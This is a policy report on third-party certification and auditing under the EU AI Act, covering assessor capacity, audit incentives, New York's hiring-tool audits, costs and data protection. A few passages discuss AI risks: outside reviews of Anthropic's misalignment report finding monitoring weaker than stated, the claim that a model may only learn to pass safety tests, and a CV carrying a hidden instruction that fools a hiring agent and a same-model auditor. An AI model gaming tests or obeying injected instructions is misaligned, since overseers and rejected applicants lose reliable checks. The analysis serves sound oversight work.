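In 2025, about half of the bodies took 13 to 18 months after signing the contract to issue a quality-system certificate. For a quality system and a product together, 60% took 13 to 18 months and 29% took 19 to 24. These figures come from IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which summarizes an earlier round of the survey.

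Hiring more assessors would shorten only the notified bodies' share of these times, which averaged 42%. Manufacturers accounted for the other 58%. In an 18-month assessment, the notified body's share is about seven and a half months, so doubling its speed would save less than four months. In the Austrian institute's survey, 48 of the 52 bodies reported that manufacturers asked to submit their technical documentation late.

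By the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 bodies were accepting new clients, so finding an assessor is no longer the main difficulty for most manufacturers. It was in the early years, and in 2023 lawmakers gave the makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to meet the new rules, partly because there were too few notified bodies. A study for the Commission, which RAPS cites, found that more than half of the companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules. They did so mainly because the rules were complex, so the shortage of assessors was not the only cause.

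#### What this suggests for AI

Biometric systems have the tightest schedule because the interim power doesn't cover them. If designation procedures begin in January 2027 and a laboratory is designated in six months, it will have five months before the obligations start. An AI assessment may be quicker than a medical one because it needs no clinical evidence, but a new assessor working without a full set of standards could be slower. There should be far fewer biometric systems than medical devices, and those already on the market can stay there unchanged, so a delay would mainly affect new products.

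For medical AI, the interim power makes a complete standstill unlikely, but existing bodies will face several deadlines at once. They have to finish assessing many older devices by the end of 2027 or 2028, and the AI obligations for medical devices begin in August 2028. They will also have to compete with other notified bodies for staff who understand both medicine and machine learning.

The medical sector offers a rough guide to how many staff would be needed if the Commission extended compulsory assessment to hiring, credit and education. At the end of 2025, its notified bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time assessment staff for about 15,000 clients, including makers of laboratory tests, or about 330 staff per 1,000 clients. The ratio for AI may be much lower, because a company that makes one hiring tool should need less attention than one that makes forty kinds of implant. Europe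 would still probably need hundreds of specialists, which looks achievable within five years but not within one.

Matching assessors to systems would also be a problem. IPN's summary lists "outside the scope of NB designation" as the reason for 26% of refused medical applications, the second most common reason after incomplete applications, at 39%. The Annex XIV codes could lead to similar refusals, especially while few bodies cover the newer technologies.

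### Other possible certifiers

Several other kinds of organisation could assess high-risk AI, either voluntarily or after seeking designation. The ratings below are rough judgements:

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Legal standing | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | Good at auditing procedures | Clients pay, accreditors supervise | None without designation | Fairly high |
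| Audit firms | Good at checking evidence and controls | Often sell consultancy too | None without designation | High |
| Specialist AI auditors | Good at testing AI | Depend on a few clients | None without designation | Low |
| Public institutes | Varies | Can avoid depending on fees | Some authorities already have a role | Low |
| Insurers and private schemes | Varies | Insurers pay for some failures | None without designation | Uncertain |

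#### Management-system certifiers

Companies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 already have auditors, clients and accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for them, including knowledge of AI, to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1. These companies could move fairly easily to auditing against EN 18286, the AI Act's quality-management standard. They could probably audit more vendors soon than any other candidate.

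But they would audit the vendor's organisation rather than test its tool. Some large testing companies certify both products and management systems, so an employer should ask which kind of accreditation a certificate was issued under.

#### Audit firms

The large accounting firms have thousands of staff experienced in checking whether a company's records support its claims. The firms follow professional standards for assurance on non-financial matters, and they have carried out many of the annual audits that EU law requires of very large online platforms. If a vendor claimed to review its logs every day, a good auditor would know how to check whether it did.

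Audit firms' main weakness as certifiers is that they also sell advice on how to build, buy and use AI. Article 31 would prevent a firm from certifying AI if its consultants had helped write the documentation, and a firm with a large consulting business could struggle to prove that its assessors were independent. Audit firms would also need to hire people who can test models, since financial auditors don't normally do that.

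#### Specialist AI auditors

Small firms that only test AI may be the most likely to find faults. They can compare selection rates for each kind of job, test whether instructions hidden in a CV affect the model, or check whether it treats career gaps unfairly. Few of the larger organisations that might certify AI could do all of this today without outside help.

Small auditing firms are the most exposed to pressure from clients. An auditor with eight equally large clients loses an eighth of its income if it refuses one of them a certificate and that client leaves, while a testing company with 800 clients would lose very little. Small firms may also struggle to afford liability insurance and the permanent legal and technical staff that Article 31 requires.

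#### Public institutes

A public institute with its own budget doesn't need to please vendors, and the state can trust it with police data or trade secrets. The AI Act already makes public market surveillance authorities the notified body for biometric systems that the police use. France's national metrology laboratory, LNE, has certified companies' procedures for developing AI since 2021.

A public institute would have difficulty finding and keeping enough staff. Governments usually pay machine-learning engineers less than technology companies do, and the small size of the AI Office's evaluation unit suggests that public expertise may be scarce. A public institute is also less independent when another part of the state made or bought the system. For example, it might hesitate to fail a tool that the interior ministry had already announced.

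#### Insurers and private schemes

An insurer loses money when a system it covers fails, so it has a reason to insist on good tests. In 1894 American fire insurers supported a new laboratory to test electrical equipment, which became Underwriters Laboratories, now one of the best-known product certifiers in the world. An insurer could similarly offer a vendor a lower premium if the vendor had its CV tool tested and gave a monitor access to its logs.

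This works for fires because the owner of a burned building makes a claim, but a rejected applicant may never learn that the tool made a mistake. Suppose a fault costs 1,000 applicants an average of €5,000 each, but only five of them sue and win €20,000 each. The applicants lose €5 million and the insurer pays €100,000, or 2% of their losses, so it would have little reason to pay for an expensive fairness test. Insurance seems more promising for AI in medical devices or machines, where victims usually know they have been hurt.

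Private schemes, such as quality labels run by an industry association, can start quickly and adapt their criteria to hiring or lending. But the association sets the criteria and its members pay for the labels, so it may be tempted to make them easy to earn. An employer should give such a label weight only if the association publishes its criteria and test results and an accreditation body supervises the assessors.

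#### Combining them

These organisations could share the work. A notified body could audit a vendor's quality system and, with the vendor's consent, subcontract the model tests to a specialist firm. The specialist wouldn't need its own designation, and it would depend on the notified body rather than the vendor for future work. The notified body would still need at least a few staff who can recognise a bad test. For a hiring tool, a management-system certifier could make the same arrangement voluntarily.

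## Do outside assessors find what self-assessment misses?

Outside assessors sometimes find serious problems that a company's own assessment missed, but assessors who depend on the company for work may keep quiet about them. Nobody has run a trial comparing self-assessment with outside assessment of AI systems. The available evidence comes from pollution audits in India, hiring tools in New York, a French maker of breast implants, and a few outside reviews of one AI company.

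### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants, mostly textile factories, that had to submit yearly pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the state regulator.

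The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

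The trial covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules for two years:

| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it has negotiated | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
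| Back-checks | None that the auditors know of | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The researchers also back-checked some of those plants without warning the auditors, to measure how honest the auditors were under the ordinary rules. In 29% of the readings, the auditor had reported pollution below the legal limit when it was above. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious.

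Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules, not from selecting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Plants had good reason to worry about honest reports, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten during the year before the trial.

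The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got all the changes at once. It compared two ways of organising outside audits and had no group of plants that assessed themselves. But it shows that outside audits can be nearly useless. The regulator trusted the ordinary reports so little that it hardly reviewed them.

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI too, because the vendor of a CV-screening tool would also choose and pay its certifier. Back-checks could work better for software, because a second assessor can run the same version of the tool on the same CVs and count how many it garbles, whereas pollution varies from day to day. A judgement about fairness would be harder to back-check, since two honest assessors could disagree about which selection ratio is acceptable. A vendor with a voluntary certificate also has much less to fear from a bad report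 than a factory that could lose its electricity.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest real test of compulsory outside audits for hiring software. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars the use of automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also give notice that they use such a tool and publish a summary of the audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's public guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

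The audit only compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law doesn't set a pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although it may still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

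Wright, Muenster and colleagues report in *Null Compliance* (2024) that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 of the required notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

#### Who decides whether the law applies?

These low numbers don't prove that employers were breaking the law, because the employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out the test. A tool is covered only if the employer does at least one of the following:

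- relies on nothing but the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors

Suppose a recruiter sees that the CV tool gave an applicant 38 out of 100 and confirms the rejection after eleven seconds. The employer could say that the law doesn't apply because the recruiter's judgement carried more weight than the score. An outsider can't tell from the employer's website whether this is true, or whether the employer uses such a tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit is consistent with both obeying and breaking the law.

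The employers' discretion also makes the published audits less informative. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported selection ratios above 0.8, the usual US rule of thumb. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that got a bad result could also have decided that the law didn't cover its tool and left the audit unpublished.

#### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence,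 the data and methods, and publication. (Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that sells such audits.)

This comparison is a second check of a regulator's work. DLA Piper reports that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office, so the difference in findings may be due more to diligence than to expertise. Neither review could detect the larger problem of employers that had wrongly published nothing, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits.

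Complaints were unlikely to reveal those employers either. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but declined to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints. This leaves a serious gap, since few rejected applicants will know to complain.

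The EU's AI Act is less exposed to this problem, because a provider that exempts itself must register the system, so authorities at least know whom to question. New York's experience also shows that requiring firms to hire an auditor achieves little if nobody checks who has hired one or reads the reports. There is still no good evidence on whether the audits made hiring fairer. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on such tools, but on how they affect employees rather than on whether the audits made hiring fairer.

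### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants that carried the CE marking but often contained cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the finished implants or the company's business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

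A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that an unannounced visit or a look at the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take every step needed to fulfil its obligations.

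The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and left national law to determine when patients can claim compensation from them. Schmitt lost in Germany, but an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

An AI vendor could cheat in much the same way, by showing the assessor an expensive language model and then running a cheaper one for customers. The assessor could catch this by checking the vendor's bills from the model's developer, the equivalent of PIP's silicone invoices, or by submitting test CVs through an ordinary customer's account.

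After the scandal, the EU required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every five years. Companies that make software to look for strokes in brain scans therefore get these visits. The AI Act's own procedure doesn't require unannounced visits, so a vendor of face-recognition software might always have time to prepare.

The PIP case is a single instance of deliberate fraud and doesn't show how often notified bodies miss faults in general. It isn't evidence for self-assessment either, because PIP would have certified itself.

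### How access changes the findings

PIP's certifier had the right to ask for more than it looked at, but many AI assessors never get such access. What an assessor can find depends on what the vendor lets it see:

| Access to the CV tool | What the assessor can find | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting CVs and reading the scores | Lower scores after a career gap | Faults that its own CVs don't trigger |
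| Training and test data | Too few older applicants, or past decisions that reflect prejudice | What the model learned from the data |
| The model's internal workings | Signs that it infers age or sex from other details | How employers use the scores |
| Logs of real use | A jump in low scores after an update | Events that the tool didn't record |

These kinds of access complement each other. If the logs show that two-column CVs scored near zero in March, the assessor still needs the right version of the tool to find the cause. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that questioning a model from outside isn't enough, partly because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. An assessor who can see inside the model is more likely to work out which inputs to try.

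#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Extra information can change an assessor's opinion, as a recent example shows. In one section of its *Risk Report* (2026), a self-assessment published in August, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section for the outside evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples that the company had withheld from the public.

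The outside assessors' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. The withheld examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public report would probably have rated the monitoring higher.

The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's own report and didn't test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could also have kept the weaker rating from readers by vetoing publication or removing any passage, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that they changed no conclusions during its review.

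METR had much more access than before for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including the private report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but this time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

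Outside review can also change what the company itself reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Preparing for a review can help too. Anthropic noticed only while gathering material for METR that its search for break-ins had missed some transcripts.

These reviews suggest that outsiders reach different judgements, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders find more faults, because nobody knows the true level of risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing such risks, because companies don't make standardised claims about them that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and a model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to pass it. This objection is strong for catastrophic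 risks from the most advanced models but much weaker for a hiring tool, because an assessor can count garbled CVs and check whether changing a name or a career gap changes the score.

### Grading an audit's independence

Auditors usually describe themselves as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. Evidence gets a higher grade the more kinds of tampering it can withstand. The other two grades concern who controls the auditor and which components the auditor's AI shares with the system it examines:

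| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation does the audit | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting |
| 2 | The company pays a separate organisation | A model and tools from a different supplier |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI components, with the relevant systems disclosed |

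The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that anyone who wants an undeserved good report will attack the weakest point. For example, someone could bribe an auditor who has perfect logs, or deceive an honest auditor with a forged log.

Suppose two auditors examine a hiring agent that reads CVs, writes to applicants and sends rejections. The first is a well-known firm hired by the vendor, and it reads the vendor's logs with an AI agent built on the same model as the hiring agent. The second is appointed and paid by a public equality body. It uses a model from another supplier and checks the logs against fingerprints that the employer has held since the day of each event.

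| | The vendor's audit | The equality body's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 3 |
| Shared components | 0 | 2 |
| Evidence | 1 | 2 |
| Overall grade | 0 | 2 |

If an applicant hides an instruction in her CV and the hiring agent obeys it, the firm's agent may well be fooled too, because it runs on the same model. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an audit like the vendor's finds and reports 8.9% of such faults, compared with 50.9% for one like the equality body's. If the vendor later rewrites the log, the vendor's audit can't detect the change, but the equality body's auditor will find that the fingerprints don't match.

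These percentages are calculated from assumptions rather than measured, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating them as detection rates for real systems. They assume, for example, that an outside firm reports 90% of the faults it finds and an internal team 60%. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the plants they audited falsely reported 29% of all readings as compliant, so they missed or concealed at least 29% of the violations. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the auditors had probably never taken the measurements, but 90% looks optimistic for a firm that wants to keep its client.

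The calculations also suggest that an outside audit can be worse than an internal one. An internal team with different AI components and well-protected records finds and reports at least 51.6% of each kind of fault, compared with as little as 8.9% for an outside firm that uses the vendor's model on tamper-evident records. The exact numbers don't matter much, but a buyer should ask which model the auditor used as well as who paid for the audit. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. That review would presumably get a 0 for shared components.

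Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies a 3 for control, but under the AI Act the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, so their own definition would give it a 2. Only the cases that the AI Office assigns come close to a 3. New York's definition of an independent auditor covers only control, so an audit there could meet it and still score 0 on both shared components and evidence.

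A high grade also doesn't mean that the auditor asked the right questions or saw the whole record. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that had to exclude 82 of 3,413 web addresses from its results because it might have read only part of each page. Its fingerprints of those pages could be genuine and still be misleading. Similarly, a CV tool could log a genuine fingerprint of only the first page of a three-page CV. Under the protocol, auditors should therefore state what each important record covers and omits.

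An audit with a low grade can still be useful. METR's October review would score badly for evidence because it relied on Anthropic's own report. But its finding about monitoring is credible, because Anthropic had no reason to invent examples that made its monitoring look weak. The grades are therefore more useful for judging favorable findings about a vendor than unfavorable ones.

### Fixing the conflict of interest

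In Gujarat, limits on repeat business and the threat of decertification didn't keep auditors honest while the plants they audited were paying them. The AI Act's independence rules have the same weakness, so stronger remedies may be needed.

#### Random assignment

If an authority assigned assessors at random, a vendor couldn't shop around for a lenient one, and an assessor wouldn't lose future work by refusing a certificate. But the assessors must be competent to assess the particular system. An authority might find only two notified bodies that can assess face recognition, and choosing between them at random would protect the public only if both were good. Vendors would also object to showing trade secrets to an assessor they hadn't chosen. The authority could let them reject an assessor with a specific conflict of interest, such as advising a competitor, but it would have to stop them from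 rejecting every strict assessor.

#### Pooled fees

Under this remedy, vendors pay into a common fund, which pays the assessors at fixed rates. This breaks the financial link and stops assessors from cutting prices so low that they can't afford to do the tests. The rate would be hard to set, because a hiring agent with access to email takes far longer to assess than a simple CV scorer. If the rate is too low, assessors will skip tests, and if it is too high, small vendors will pay for work they don't need. A flat fee also rewards an assessor who does very little, unless someone checks the work.

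#### Back-checks

In a back-check, another assessor repeats part of the work without warning. If an assessor issues ten certificates a year and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one gets checked is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). So even a modest programme would make it risky to invent results.

However, the second assessor may miss the same problems as the first, especially if both use the same AI model or the same test CVs. Back-checks also work better for measurements than for judgements. An assessor could defend its decision to approve a selection ratio of 0.75, but not a report of 300 tests when it ran 40.

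#### Liability

Assessors would have a reason to look harder if applicants or patients could claim compensation for careless assessments. The PIP breast implant case shows the limits of this remedy, since the victims' rights depended on national law and their lawsuits took years. It would help even less in hiring, where few victims make a claim. Strict liability could also drive small specialist auditors out of the market or make assessors refuse unusual systems. Limiting liability to negligence, such as reporting tests that the assessor never ran, would reduce that risk, but victims would then have to prove what the assessor did.

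#### Why one remedy may not be enough

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes in Gujarat depended on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could have taken the higher fees and still filed false reports. Back-checks would also have been weak without random assignment, because plants would still have preferred auditors known to be lenient.

Back-checks would be the easiest remedy to introduce for AI, since they leave the vendor free to choose its assessor. But they would need serious consequences to outweigh the value of a reputation for leniency. An authority could publish each assessor's back-check results and suspend the designation of any that repeatedly certified systems based on tests it hadn't run. Voluntary certificates need no designation, so an accreditation body could withdraw the certifier's accreditation instead, but a certifier without accreditation would lose only its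 reputation.

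## What would logging and certification cost in money, privacy and secrecy?

A vendor that already has good quality procedures will probably spend tens of thousands of euros, mostly on staff time, to make one high-risk AI system comply with the AI Act. A small vendor that has to create those procedures first could pay more than €150,000 in the first year. Disk space for the logs costs almost nothing. The logs contain personal data about job applicants and recruiters, who lose some privacy even though they didn't choose the tool. Assessors may also need to see information that vendors want to keep secret.

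### The estimates from 2021

Most cost figures in circulation date from 2021, when the Act was only a proposal. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, prepared for the Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated costs using the example of an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The Commission used only some of their figures in its own assessment, so Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, advise readers to treat the two documents as separate sources.

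| Estimate | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, requirements | €6,000–7,000 per system | The provider's extra work, beyond what it would do anyway |
| Commission, operation | €5,000–8,000 a year | The deployer's human oversight |
| Commission, verification | €3,000–7,500 per system | An assessor's review of the documents |
| Study, assessment of one product | €16,800–23,000 | Paperwork, document review, tests and an audit |
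| Study, new quality system | €193,000–330,050, then €71,400 a year | Quality and security procedures, outside audits and one product, for a firm with 100 employees |

The Commission's figures appear in a table published with the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the first draft a negative opinion.

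The study's €23,000 figure consists of €4,800 for the provider's paperwork and €18,200 for 49 hours of an assessor's time. Checking the record-keeping takes eight of those hours and costs €2,800. The lower figure, €16,800, is for products that already need an outside assessment, because the two assessments can share some of the paperwork and tests.

The Commission left out the cost of a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), its staff thought including the cost would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have such a system. This is plausible for a medical device manufacturer but less so for a start-up that sells hiring software.

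The Commission's estimate of €8,000 a year for human oversight looks too low for a busy hiring tool. At the study's wage of €32 an hour, it pays for 250 hours. For an employer that receives 200,000 applications a year, that allows 4.5 seconds per application.

### Newer figures and higher claims

Experts at a workshop for the study objected that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. Bauer Group's *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go*, one company's unfinished internal guide, uses about €120. It estimates 268 to 536 hours of work, or €32,000 to €64,000, for a high-risk system that the company assesses itself, and then €12,000 to €25,000 a year. If a system would need a notified body, the guide automatically rules out selling it in the EU.

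Assessors' prices have also turned out higher than the Commission expected. BSI, a testing company that was still seeking designation as a notified body, published its prices in *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025). It charges €4,356 a day to review technical documentation, with a three-day minimum, so a review costs at least €13,068. The Commission's highest estimate was €7,500.

Suppose a face-recognition vendor with 40 employees needs six days for its quality system and five for its documentation:

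| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Application | €6,535 |
| Quality system, 6 days at €2,390 | €14,340 |
| Technical documentation, 5 days at €4,356 | €21,780 |
| Annual management fee | €2,720 |
| Total | €45,375 |
| Total after the 15% discount for small firms | €38,569 |

Missing standards add to the cost. European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that compliance and verification cost 34% more without harmonised standards, based on a survey of companies. But 40% of the respondents gave no figure, and the Commission seems to have counted them as expecting no increase:

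0.20 × 80% + 0.133 × 65% + 0.267 × 35% ≈ 34%

This sum counts "over 80%" as 80% and uses the midpoints of the other two ranges. The average among companies that gave a figure is about 57%.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the exaggerated claim that the AI Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS, which led the Commission's cost study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had applied a 17% cost increase to all investment in AI. The study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and the 17% was for companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements. CEPS was defending its own work, but its objection is correct. The €31 billion figure has continued to circulate, for instance in The Parliament Magazine's headline *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

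DIGITALEUROPE's more recent *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) puts the initial cost for a small or medium-sized firm at €319,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. The €319,000 matches the study's upper estimate for a firm with 50 employees and no quality system, and it includes the first year's running costs, which the study puts at €71,400. DIGITALEUROPE also cites a total of €600,000, including more than €200,000 for external certification, which most vendors of hiring, credit and education software don't have to buy.

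If the vendor of the CV-screening tool has 50 employees and no quality system, the study's method gives a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000. Internal control does not require the outside audits and reviews, and without them the cost falls to about €156,000 to €231,000. Compulsory outside assessment would add the difference, roughly €60,000 to €88,000. If the vendor has only one customer, with 200,000 applications a year, €88,000 comes to 44 cents per application. With fifty such customers, it comes to less than one cent. These figures exclude the cost of delay. Waiting a year for a certificate could cost a start-up more than the assessor's fees.

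### Why logging costs more than storage

The CV tool produces about 100,000 records in six months. At 20 kilobytes each, they take up 2 gigabytes. If cloud storage costs 3 cents per gigabyte a month, the vendor pays at most 36 cents to store them for those six months. Keeping a 500-kilobyte copy of every CV would add 50 gigabytes, which would cost at most €9.

Someone also has to read the alerts and look after the logs. The hours in this example are guesses, while the two wages come from the study and Bauer Group:

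| Work over six months | Hours | At €32 an hour | At €120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking alerts, half an hour each working day | 65 | €2,080 | €7,800 |
| Investigating two alarms | 40 | €1,280 | €4,800 |
| Managing security, access and deletion, two hours a week | 52 | €1,664 | €6,240 |
| Total | 157 | €5,024 | €18,840 |

Even if the work took a tenth of this time, it would cost more than fifty times as much as the storage.

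Real-time monitoring becomes expensive if a person has to be on duty day and night. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times costs at least €280,000 at the lower wage. A hospital may need constant staffing for software that detects strokes. If a hiring tool triggers an alert at night, a program can pause the scoring and leave the alert for staff to handle in the morning.

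### Does data protection law allow the logs?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any record that an organisation can connect to a person. An organisation may collect such data only for a specific purpose, may not collect more than it needs, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. A log of who applied for a job and how a tool scored them falls under these rules.

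The AI Act does not override data protection law. Under Article 2(7), which the European Union reworded in 2026, that law still applies to personal data that companies process because of the Act. The two exceptions are for bias testing under Article 4a and for certain supervised test environments.

The six-month minimum for logs is mostly compatible with the GDPR, which allows an organisation to process data when the law requires it. A job applicant therefore can't normally make an employer delete the log of her application after two months. But the minimum doesn't justify logging more than is needed, such as applicants' social media posts that the hiring tool never used.

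After six months, the employer needs another reason to keep the logs, such as defending itself in court. In Germany, an applicant who suspects discrimination as soon as she is rejected normally has two months to claim compensation and another three to sue. An employer there could reasonably keep most records for about six months, and those needed for a dispute for longer. The European Commission has promised joint guidelines with the EU's data protection authorities on how the two laws interact.

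### Recruiters in the log

The log also records the work of the employer's recruiters. An entry showing that recruiter R-07 confirmed a rejection after eleven seconds helps an investigator judge whether human oversight was real. Her manager could use entries like this to measure how fast she works or how often she disagrees with the tool.

That could undermine the oversight. If recruiters think overruling the tool will count against them, they will probably agree with it more often. The log would then show few overrides, and the vendor might conclude the tool was working well.

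The GDPR's purpose limitation rule gives recruiters some protection, since an employer that collects the data to check the tool can't simply reuse it for performance reviews. National law can go further. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say in whether and how employers introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The 2024 text of the Act in AGORA's archive lets member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that give workers more protection, and allows collective agreements to do the same. If the employer used AI to evaluate recruiters from their overrides, that software could itself be high-risk under Annex III.

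A sensible agreement would give managers override rates for whole teams and reveal a recruiter's identity only during an investigation. But a team's average can hide one recruiter who approves every rejection without reading the CV.

### What privacy measures take away from an investigator

| Measure | How it protects people | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| References instead of raw inputs | The log points to a CV stored elsewhere | The chance to rerun the tool, if someone has deleted the CV |
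| Pseudonyms | A number replaces the applicant's name | The link between two applications by the same person |
| Access controls | Engineers see errors and scores but not CVs | Time, because someone has to approve access to the CV |
| Timed deletion | Old records can't leak | Evidence of faults that come to light late |

If an employer replaces the names in the log with numbers but can still match the two, the GDPR still applies to the employer's use of the log. The pseudonyms mainly limit the damage if someone copies the log.

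Deletion can happen in stages. After six months, the employer could delete the CVs and individual records but keep monthly totals for each version of the tool. An investigator could still see that very low scores became more common after an update in March, but could no longer find the applicants or test their CVs.

Timed deletion can also work with tamper-evident logs. The employer deletes the record and the random value that the system added before hashing it, and keeps only the hash. The rest of the hash chain remains verifiable, and nobody can feasibly work out the contents of the deleted record.

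### Sensitive data for bias tests

An employer can't compare selection rates for ethnic groups without some information about applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data, including data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The prohibition doesn't cover sex or age, so testing for bias against women or older applicants is legally easier.

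Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It replaces and broadens an exception in the 2024 text. Deployers, and companies with other AI systems, may now use it too, though it doesn't oblige them to test for bias. The exception already applies, so a vendor can test its tool before the high-risk obligations begin. All of these conditions must be met:

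- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- technical limits restrict reuse, and the data are secure and pseudonymised
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access
- no other party receives or gains access to the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
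- its records explain why it needed the data

Under the first condition, the vendor should start with artificial CVs. It could submit pairs that differ only in the applicant's name and check whether CVs with names common in a minority group score lower. This test would not show whether the tool undervalues a foreign qualification that many people in that group hold. The vendor might need data on real applicants to find that out.

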